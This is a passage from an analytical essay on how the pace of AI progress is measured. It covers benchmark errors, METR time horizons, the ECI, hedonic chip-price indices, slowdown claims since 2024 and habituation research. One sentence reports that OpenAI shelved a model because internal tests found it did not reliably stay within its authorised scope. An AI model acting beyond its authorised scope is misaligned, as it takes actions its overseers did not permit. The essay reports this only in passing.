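Some benchmarks contain many errors, which limit the highest possible score. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. The ECI formula doesn't account for this limit, so a score of 95% places a model about 2.9 units above the benchmark, however capable the model is. A field could therefore keep improving at full speed but appear to have stopped. Combining 38 benchmarks limits the effect of any one of them, and Ho and colleagues point out that users can leave out tests they don't trust or give them less weight.

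Benchmark scores can also reflect what developers have chosen to work on. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. If a company shifted its effort away from coding, its progress on SWE-bench could appear to slow even if its overall pace had not fallen.

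Leaked answers would have the opposite effect, since a model that has seen the solutions in training scores higher than it should. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so it can check for this by excluding the public ones. Most models' 50% horizons changed little, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell 40%, from almost 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The difference came almost entirely from four machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always completed three of them, which its predecessor completed at most half the time. METR's analyst considered the scores legitimate because the model is especially good at optimisation problems.

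So there was probably no leak, which makes the example more worrying. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor either more than doubled that or raised it by roughly half, depending on a handful of tasks that METR could reasonably have left out.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Some of those tasks probably count as long only because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the models that succeed at them. One correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The distortion is worst for the longest tasks, so it inflates the newest models' horizons most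 and could partly conceal a slowdown.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. But multiplying every task's length by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so an error distorts the measured pace only if it varies with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart suggests.

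### New software, new tasks, new arithmetic

When METR moved to version 1.1, it also replaced the software it uses to run models on the tasks. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The measured gain from o3 to Sonnet 4.5 was therefore 30% with the old software and 110% with the new. The estimates are noisy and the rise for Sonnet 4.5 may be chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, probably because its prompts and tools suited them.

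Most of the revision to the measured history of AI progress came from changes to the tasks, while the models stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily pass without doing the work.

| | Old suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
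| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Older models moved down and newer ones up, so the measured growth rate since 2023 rose by about a quarter. Over the last few months of 2025 the revision worked in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months after GPT-5. On the old suite its horizon was 2.1 times as long, which is a doubling in less than the three and a half months. On the new suite it was only 1.5 times as long, which would mean a doubling every six months. An observer looking for a slowdown in late 2025 could have found one or ruled one out by choosing the suite. (Two models are far too few for either conclusion, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.)

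In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time-horizon estimates. The old calculation penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had overstated the horizons of recent models. The correction cut some of them by up to 20%, which is a little over five weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. Anyone who compared a new model's corrected value with an older model's uncorrected one would have seen a small slowdown caused only by the correction.

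The corrected method still gives odd results when a model fails very easy tasks, as Opus 4.6 sometimes does. The formula can fit these failures only by making the whole curve shallower. When METR's analyst changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. A successor that was just as good at long tasks but made no careless mistakes would therefore appear a quarter worse on one published horizon and much better on the other.

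Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The resulting estimates generally fall within METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. The choice of analysis matters more as models solve more of the suite's tasks, because fewer failures remain to constrain the curve.

### A false slowdown in chip prices

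An official statistic can go wrong in the same way. In the American producer price index, microprocessor prices fell rapidly from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and then almost stopped falling. Economists treat falling prices for chips of a given quality as a sign of technical progress, so the index suggested that progress had slowed sharply. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018) that the apparent slowdown came largely from the way the index worked.

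The index used matched models, which means it compared the price of a chip with the price of the same chip a little later. Suppose a chip costs $300, and a year later the maker releases one twice as fast for the same price. If the maker halves the price of the old chip so that people will still buy it, the index correctly falls by 50%. If the maker leaves the old chip at $300 and lets its sales dwindle, the index doesn't fall at all, even though the technology has advanced just as much.

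Intel, the leading producer, moved from the first practice towards the second in the mid-2000s. Byrne and his co-authors therefore estimated how price depends on performance across different chips, a method known as a hedonic index, and found that the price of a given level of performance had kept falling fast. A hedonic index has its own weakness, since it depends on choosing the right measure of performance. But the official slowdown had already been puzzling because there was independent evidence that chips were still getting faster rapidly.

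The statisticians were still using a method that had worked for years, but it no longer worked because the industry had changed its behaviour. Someone who trusted the index because of its long record would have been misled.

### Did AI speed up in 2024?

Measures can also show accelerations that did not happen, so it matters how strong the evidence is for the best-documented change of pace in AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four series for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

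The researchers fitted eight candidate curves to each series. One was a single straight line. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a line with at most one bend, with the bend allowed only if the data justified it. The other five all get steeper with time. They range from a curve that steepens very gradually, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

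A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, compared its predictions with what followed, then added the next observation and repeated this until the data ran out. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between releases so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. To see which other curves might have ranked first with slightly different data, they left out observations in turn.

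For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves did almost as well on each series, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. The main conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. This might be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on in recent training. But the series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little statistical power to detect a change. The researchers also warn that the other three series consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers,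 so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The agreement among the three series is also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. Epoch AI designed the study to find accelerations, which was reasonable for the question it asked but makes the study a poor test for a slowdown. Five of the eight curves can only bend upwards, and none can level off gradually, so a slow decline in the pace could show up only as a single bend or a difference between the two groups of models.

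Part of the change in the time horizon may come from the scale. The best models crossed the easy stretch that Fithian found, from 2 to 30 minutes, at about the time of the supposed acceleration. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February, had one of 60. But at least some of the acceleration was probably real, because growth didn't slow again above 30 minutes, as it should have if the scale were the whole explanation. The horizon reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling in less than four months.

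Any such comparison also depends on how fast progress was before the change. When METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, it warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, as Infobae noted. A return to the normal pace looks like an acceleration after slow years and like a slowdown after exceptionally fast ones.

### Two years to establish a change

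Ho and colleagues date the change to April 2024. Before then, the best models gained 0.352 units of capability a year on their original scale. Afterwards they gained 0.689 a year, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the twofold increase Ho and colleagues set as their threshold for declaring an acceleration.

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave the first published hint, noting that the trend might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. Ho and colleagues published their estimate in late 2025. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The old task suite would have given 109 days, so most of the difference came from new models and the rest from new tasks. Epoch AI called the acceleration clear in April 2026,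 two years after the estimated break. Detecting a change of this size would take several months if errors cancel out and about three years if shocks last, so the actual wait fell between the two.

The starting date may be too early. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024. If capability jumped then and rose more steeply afterward, a method that requires the two lines to meet has to start the steeper one before the jump. Counting from September, the first hint came after six months and the confident statement after about nineteen. A September start also fits Epoch's straight line for the ECI, which begins that month.

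Faster methods exist, but they raise more false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which every model's progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When they simulated steady progress, however, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be at most 2.6 times as likely with one as without, so someone who had given an acceleration a 10% chance should raise that to about 23% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

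They tested it only on accelerations. Slowdowns would probably take longer to detect, since a slower field sets fewer records.

The uncertainty could shift a forecast by two years. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a member of the METR team extended both growth rates into the future. AI systems would complete software tasks that take a newcomer a month by the end of 2027 at the rate since 2024, or by the end of 2029 at the rate since 2019. The author expected the faster rate to be the better guide, but a careful forecaster could have defended either date until the acceleration was well established.

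## Which gains can be seen, and the AI slowdowns announced since 2024

Most people judge the pace of AI by the products they use rather than by measures such as the ECI. Since 2024, users, journalists and some leading researchers have concluded several times that progress was slow or slowing. Products are an unreliable guide because visible gains can lag behind underlying progress or outlast it.

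### Gains that most users never meet

Progress can move into work that few people do. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, gave the example of a set of PhD-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. In June 2023, the best model did barely better than chance on the hardest of them. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model to outscore human experts, and three months later o3 improved on o1's scores by 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 4.4% to about 72% within a year. Someone who used a chatbot to write emails would not have noticed these gains, but could still see it miscount the letters in "strawberry".

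Lovely conceded that these hidden gains might amount to less than the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He also based part of his case, in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* in his newsletter Obsolete, on a paper that MIT has since retracted. The paper reported that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. The evidence for rising test scores was stronger than the evidence for any effect on science.

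By late 2026 the specialist gains had become much larger, if the reports are right, though someone who asked Claude for recipes would still get much the same ones as before. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

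AI's answers to everyday questions may have little room left to improve, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in September 2025 in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress*. Easy projects get done first, and the best models already answer a wide range of ordinary questions almost perfectly. Other questions, such as the meaning of life, are too vague for the answers to get much better. That leaves hard problems in fields like biology, where progress takes years to reach anyone because new drugs still have to go through clinical trials. Cowen therefore expected people to complain that AI was failing them even as it kept advancing.

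If he is right, everyday use, much like a saturated benchmark, reveals little of a new model's improvement. Suppose someone asks ten questions a day and a new model raises the share of correct answers from 95% to 98%. Wrong answers go from one every two days to one every five. Few people keep a count that would reveal this change.

Anyone could use Cowen's argument to excuse a real stagnation, since it explains in advance why users see no improvement. But it also predicts that scores on hard problems will keep rising. If those scores flattened while the tests still left room for higher ones, his argument would no longer explain the lack of visible gains.

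Many users also never use the best models. According to Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, 84% of the tokens (small pieces of text) on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models, go to models that aren't state of the art. Six models handle most of the traffic, with about 77% of the best performance at 2.5% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the best models stopped improving, users of these six wouldn't notice, at least until cheaper models stopped improving too.

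A model can become more capable and less useful at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that most of the feedback was negative. Zvi found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its new models nice to work with. On most of the charts OpenAI chose to publish, its best scores were close to Anthropic's, but it reached any given score at a far lower price. A fall in price is progress, but someone who follows only the top scores will miss it.

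### The lag between research and release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Outsiders therefore saw GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 in November, but not the model in between. Because the gap resulted from a safety decision, they could not use it to judge the pace of OpenAI's research.

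Let *U*(*t*) be the capability that a company's research has reached by time *t*, and *ℓ* the lag before the company releases it. The visible level is then

*V*(*t*) = *U*(*t* − *ℓ*)

With a constant lag, outsiders see the true pace, only late. If the lag itself changes at a rate of *ℓ′*, the visible pace is

*V′* = *U′* × (1 − *ℓ′*)

where *U′* is the pace at the time of the research. The table gives three invented cases in ECI points a year.

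| Lag over the year | Underlying pace | Visible pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 12 months | 14 | 14 |
| Shrinks from 12 months to 6 | 9.3 | 14 |
| Grows from 6 months to 12 | 14 | 7 |

A company can thus hide a one-third fall in the pace of its research by steadily shortening the lag between finishing a model and releasing it. It can't do this for long, because the lag can't shrink below zero. Conversely, longer safety testing can halve the visible pace while research continues at the same speed. Even if the lag is constant, outsiders can't see the first data on a slowdown until the lag has passed.

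Actual lags between research and release are hard to measure because research enters products piece by piece. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 as the end of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Some of that work may have reached users earlier. By contrast, OpenAI announced o3 about three and a half months after its predecessor.

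One advance can also lead to several releases. OpenAI built o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o, and The Decoder suggested that GPT-5.5 could support a similar series. A company that stopped improving its base models could still release better reasoning models for some time. It could also improve its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Lovely credits scaffolding with much of the progress in AI agents during 2024.

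Users might see improvements for even longer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argue that applications lag far behind what models can already do (*Is AI progress slowing down?*, quoted in Willison 2024). For example, a food-delivery app that works 80% of the time is useless, even though the model behind it can do the task. Making the app reliable takes separate work, which differs for each application. Products could therefore keep getting better for years after the models stop improving.

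### November 2024: the limits of scaling

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever suggested that AI was slowing because larger models no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg had just reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic. Lovely recounts that many articles then declared that AI had hit a wall. The claim matched a common feeling that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Willison also saw no convincing leap from any of the big laboratories after GPT-4.

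Sutskever knew the methods firsthand, but he already had a company with a rival approach to promote. That doesn't make him wrong about scaling. However, his evidence concerned one method, while the conclusion in the articles was about the whole field. That conclusion follows only if nothing replaces the method, and o1, which gained its advantage by using more computation on each answer, had already been out for two months.

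Nobody could check the slowdown claim against METR's time horizons or the ECI at the time, because both appeared only in 2025. Later analysis using those measures dates the start of an acceleration to between April and September 2024, two to seven months before the slowdown story spread.

Nobody could have established that acceleration in November 2024 either, since even an ideal observer would have needed more time. Doubt was therefore reasonable, and larger training runs may have been yielding smaller gains than before. But those who announced that the whole field had stalled were wrong.

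OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. François Chollet, a co-creator of the ARC-AGI benchmark known as a sceptic of scaling, called it a "genuine breakthrough". The next day, according to Obsolete, readers could still find headlines in The New York Times, WIRED, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggesting that AI was slowing down. Lovely thought the individual articles contained important reporting but that the overall picture was misleading.

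He had made a similar mistake. In June 2024 he wrote that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4 and predicted that the next generation would disappoint. By January he had withdrawn this, mainly because of reasoning models. He was a journalist and could correct himself using only published scores, though on tests that most readers had never heard of.

### August 2025: the reception of GPT-5

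Lovely's abandoned prediction came true in one sense. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users and commentators found it a smaller step than they had expected from its name, and some took this as a sign that AI was levelling off. They judged mostly from their own use of the model. Few of them had anything to sell, but OpenAI had a clear interest in high expectations, which it then failed to meet.

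The name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, but people had already been using models better than GPT-4. GPT-4 came out nearly three years after GPT-3. At a steady 14 ECI points a year, that gap produces a gain of about 40 points, while a model that replaces its predecessor after four months gains fewer than five. More frequent releases therefore make each one less impressive, even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

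At the time, there was some support for the disappointment in METR's chart. On the task suite then in use, the 50% time horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, to 138 minutes for GPT-5. At that rate it would double about every 200 days, slower than the 109 days METR later calculated for the period since 2024 on the same suite. But two models are too few to establish a slowdown, and the horizon grew much faster with the next step. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it doubled about every four and a half months.

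The ECI, which came out after the debate, shows no sign of a stall. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was first released in June 2024, a rise of about 17 points a year. If GPT-5's reception counts as a slowdown signal, it was a second false alarm, this time based on the size of one release.

### April 2026: "surprisingly slow"

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow". In the same statement, he promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as The Decoder reported.

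Pachocki compared progress with what he had expected, not with the pace of earlier years. A field can speed up and still disappoint someone who expected it to speed up more. His remark is also less candid than it sounds, because a company that has just released a model has good reason to tell customers and investors that the real gains are about to come, and that promise is more impressive if recent progress seems slow. He may have based it on unreleased work, but he gave reporters no figures to check it against.

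In the same month, Epoch AI called the acceleration since 2024 clear. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also maintained that capability was accelerating. One of its main examples was the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores from 60% to nearly 100% in a year.

That example is too ambiguous to support the conclusion. Lovely's figures for the same benchmark show a rise from 4.4% to 72% over the previous year, so the gain shrank from about 68 percentage points to at most 40. On the ECI's curve, the earlier rise equals about 4.0 units. The later one equals 4.2 if "near 100%" means 99%, but only 2.5 if it means 95%. The same sentence could therefore describe a slight acceleration or a large slowdown. Epoch's comparison of forecasts on several series is much better evidence.

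Pachocki's promise has not yet shown up as a steeper public trend. The ECI stayed on the same straight line from before his remark until at least September. The evidence of a faster pace during 2026 comes from inside Anthropic and is based partly on unreleased models.

### October 2026: developers turn to cheaper models

The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, from October 2026, makes a claim about customers. Spending data from that summer are consistent with it. Ramp, which tracks what companies spend, found that the share of AI spending going to the most advanced models fell from 53% at the start of August to 45% at the beginning of September. But Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse*, which reports the figures, adds that this share has gone up and down before.

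Cost explains much of the change. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses with mounting bills realised they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, compared with $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark.

Vercel, which runs a gateway between software and AI models, recorded one such switch. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model, accounted for 13.2% of all spending through the gateway in July and only 4.9% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Nine in ten teams that had used it cut back, and more of them moved to Claude Opus 5 than to any other model. But Opus 5 was newer than Fable 5 and cost roughly half as much per token.

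Developers will also still pay for a new model they want. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models through the gateway. Vercel later reported that teams were adopting new models faster than before. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, more than half of language model requests went to models less than two months old, up from under three in ten. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that a typical model peaks about four weeks after launch and has a half-life of around six weeks.

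Clubic cautions that the gateway's customers don't represent the market. They chose a tool whose main attraction is easy switching, and Vercel benefits if people believe that everyone has to switch often. The figures do show that developers in general are still interested in new models, although they are less willing to pay for the best one.

Neither trend measures the pace of progress. Each task needs a certain level of capability, and a developer gains little by paying for more. As models improve, cheap ones become good enough for a growing share of tasks, whether progress in the best models is steady, speeding up or slowing down. Rapid switching doesn't prove rapid progress either, since even a small improvement is worth switching for when changing models is easy.

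### November 2026: AI100 on scaling

On 10 November the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, published its third report. The twelve-member panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, writes that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running short of new, high-quality data and becoming too expensive. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning. Her article's headline described scaling as "running out of road".

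The panel was writing about the method and did not announce a slowdown. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's twelve main findings, which also include the judgement that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented. If that pace continues, the panel expects the next five years to be as surprising. AI100 is based at the same Stanford institute that said in April that capability was accelerating. The two positions are compatible because a field can run short of one input and make up for it with another.

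Sutskever had also made much the same argument about scaling two years earlier, in November 2024, and the ECI rose steadily over those two years as developers shifted their effort towards reasoning. Limits on data and computing power therefore need not slow the field, though reasoning may not keep compensating for them. The panel as a body has no product to sell, which counts in its favour. It also admits that a report written every five years will be out of date by the time people read it.

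It may become possible to test the scaling claim directly. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published figures on how the perplexity of its base models improved over time and proposed this as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. These figures describe models before any training in reasoning, so a long series could show whether the older method was yielding less even while the products improved. They would be a poor measure of the field as a whole because they leave out the gains from that later training.

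The data from autumn 2026 don't show clearly whether overall progress has slowed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at the top of the ECI on 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra had come out in early September, so no model had beaten its score for about seven weeks. That gap is ordinary for an index that has averaged about seven new records a year, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 may have lengthened it. Kinniment and colleagues report rapid improvement, while Naam finds real work falling further behind the forecasts.

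If the pace halved abruptly in September 2026, it would take until at least March 2027 to establish this from the ECI, even if all the noise cancelled out. Anyone who was certain either way in early December was going beyond the evidence.

### What an insider's word is worth

People inside the laboratories can see models and results that outsiders can't. When newspapers wrote about a slowdown in December 2024, some of OpenAI's staff must already have known how well o3 was doing. But in the essay that Willison quotes, Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl argue that outsiders should probably give insiders' views less weight, because insiders have an incentive to say what serves their commercial interests and "a track record of doing so". The three writers consider the reasons for giving insiders more weight unimportant.

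That underrates access, at least when companies hold models back. But access helps the public only if insiders would say something different when progress is slow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insider has a 95% chance of saying progress is fast when it is and an 80% chance of saying so when it isn't, and otherwise reports a slowdown. If a listener starts out thinking a slowdown is 10% likely, hearing that progress is fast lowers that only to about 9%. Hearing a report of a slowdown raises it to about 31%, because an insider is four times as likely to report one when it is real.

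An admission therefore deserves more attention than a reassurance, provided it goes against the speaker's interest. Sutskever's and Pachocki's remarks both sound like admissions, but Sutskever's supported a rival approach and Pachocki's came with a promise of better products. Readers can discount both remarks for this reason without assuming that either man was insincere, since people tend to believe in the approach they have chosen to work on, and even an honest insider can see a biased selection of the evidence.

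Insiders' actions may be more informative than their statements. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But the researchers didn't pay those prices or make those sacrifices, and OpenAI sells the agents. Even if the agents are as valuable as the answers imply, their value doesn't show the pace of progress. Developers have also misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work.

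An outsider with inside access avoids part of this problem. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and could publish their overall conclusions freely, although the company redacted some of the evidence. METR admits in its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Readers can rely on METR's judgement instead of the company's account of its own progress, but they have to rely on it more than METR considers ideal. According to Zvi, OpenAI has since announced that it will also admit outside evaluators in some form. If outside evaluators regularly publish comparable figures, readers could notice a later slowdown inside a laboratory before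 it runs out of releases.

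## How people get used to constant novelty

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated or constant. Sutskever was describing it when he told Patel that people get used to things fast, and a field that announces an impressive new model every few weeks offers plenty of repetition. It is less clear how habituation affects a practitioner's chance of noticing a slowdown. New models still arrive when a field slows, and the practitioner may miss the change as long as each one still feels new. But if expectations have risen with the pace, a slowdown should come as a letdown.

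The outcome depends on what people compare the latest models with. Suppose an index gains 14 points a year for three years and then 7 a year. The table shows how this record looks from three reference points.

| Compared with | Last fast year | First slow year | Second slow year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level at the start | +42 | +49 | +56 |
| The level a year earlier | +14 | +7 | +7 |
| The previous year's gain | 0 | −7 | 0 |

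People who compare the field today with how it was when they joined see ever more progress and no slowdown. Those who compare this year's models with last year's see that the gains have halved. People who expect each year to bring as much as the one before are disappointed once, and then the slower pace seems normal to them.

Psychologists have studied several mechanisms that could produce either outcome, mostly with students, online volunteers or social-media users. None of these studies tested researchers judging their own field. Most concern a changing level, such as a colour or a temperature, while a slowdown is a change of rate. Applying them to a slowdown therefore takes an extra inference, which in one case reverses what the study seems to imply.

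### Gradual change in plain view

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed slowly over 12 seconds, such as a chimney fading from a house. To check that the changes were large enough to see, they first swapped the original for the altered picture instantly. Nine viewers found 97% of the objects that appeared or vanished and 92% of the colour changes.

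The first experiment had 35 participants. Eleven of them watched objects slowly appear or vanish and found 64% of the changes. Another 13 saw the original picture, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. They found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The remaining 11 saw only one picture of each pair and guessed what might change, and they were right 16% of the time.

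In the second experiment, 36 people in three equal groups looked for changes of colour. People found 31% of the slow changes and 41% of the changes across the blank screen, where guessing alone would have found 20%. After the usual correction for lucky guesses, they saw about 14% of the slow changes.

These people knew that something was changing and were looking for it. The size of the altered area made no reliable difference, and anyone who looked at the right spot could see the change happen. Simons and colleagues tentatively suggest that viewers trust a visible change to catch their attention and so don't memorise the picture, whereas a blank screen forces them to remember what came before. One participant in a pilot study worked this out for herself and studied the picture at the start, closed her eyes until the film ended, and then compared the two pictures.

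By analogy, a practitioner could watch a field closely every day and still miss a gradual slowdown. But the viewers failed because they didn't know where to look, not because they had grown used to anything. Someone who follows a single chart knows where to look, so the analogy works better for a field with hundreds of tests and products, where a slowdown might begin in a few while practitioners are watching the others.

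The way data is presented can also affect how people judge change. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years. The others saw only whether the local lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the correlation with time in each pair of graphs, so the trends were equally strong. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The result was similar with 247 people and records of real lakes.

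Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in a second experiment, with 398 people. The underlying trend was perfectly steady, yet 73% of those who saw the yes-or-no graph reported a change point, as did 56% of those who saw temperatures. These shares may be too high, because the question defined a change point as any pronounced deviation from the typical pattern, which could include a single unusual winter, but the difference between the groups still needs explaining. A statistical model for detecting sudden breaks also located them with more confidence in the yes-or-no data. However, the model assumes that there was one sudden break and estimates only when it happened, so it could not have shown that the change was gradual.

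So a yes-or-no display made gradual change easier to perceive, partly by making people see breaks that weren't there. Both effects matter for AI, where much of the news is yes-or-no, such as whether a model proved a theorem. A chart could show, for each quarter, whether any model set a new ECI record. If records arrive at random, averaging seven a year, about 17% of quarters will have none. At half that rate, 42% will have none. A reader would see a slowdown more easily on this chart than on a wobbly line, but would also see dry spells when the field's pace had not changed.

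Liu and colleagues note that their participants saw the whole record in one sitting. Practitioners see their field's record as it unfolds, and their memory of the early part may have changed by the time they see the later part.

### A reference point that moves

The best evidence on how quickly people's idea of normal shifts comes from a study of posts about the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For every county and week, they counted the posts about the weather and compared the temperature with the average for the same place and week in the 1980s. Some counties had warmed since then and others had cooled, by different amounts in different seasons, so the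 researchers could compare how people reacted to the same weather after different changes in temperature.

People commented more on unusual temperatures at first, but less as those temperatures recurred. In cold weeks, a temperature three degrees Celsius below the old average stopped attracting extra comment once a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. In hot, humid weeks the extra comment faded even faster, though this estimate is less precise. The pattern fits people judging temperatures against the weather of two to eight years ago, with the most weight on two to four years ago.

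Moore and colleagues then checked whether people had stopped minding extreme temperatures by measuring the mood of all the posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened the mood of these posts after five to ten years, so people had stopped remarking on the temperatures without getting used to their effects.

This looks like support for the missed slowdown, since people took a new climate for granted within a few years. The arithmetic points the other way. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees a year and the reference point lies on average *k* years back, each year feels

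*r* × *k*

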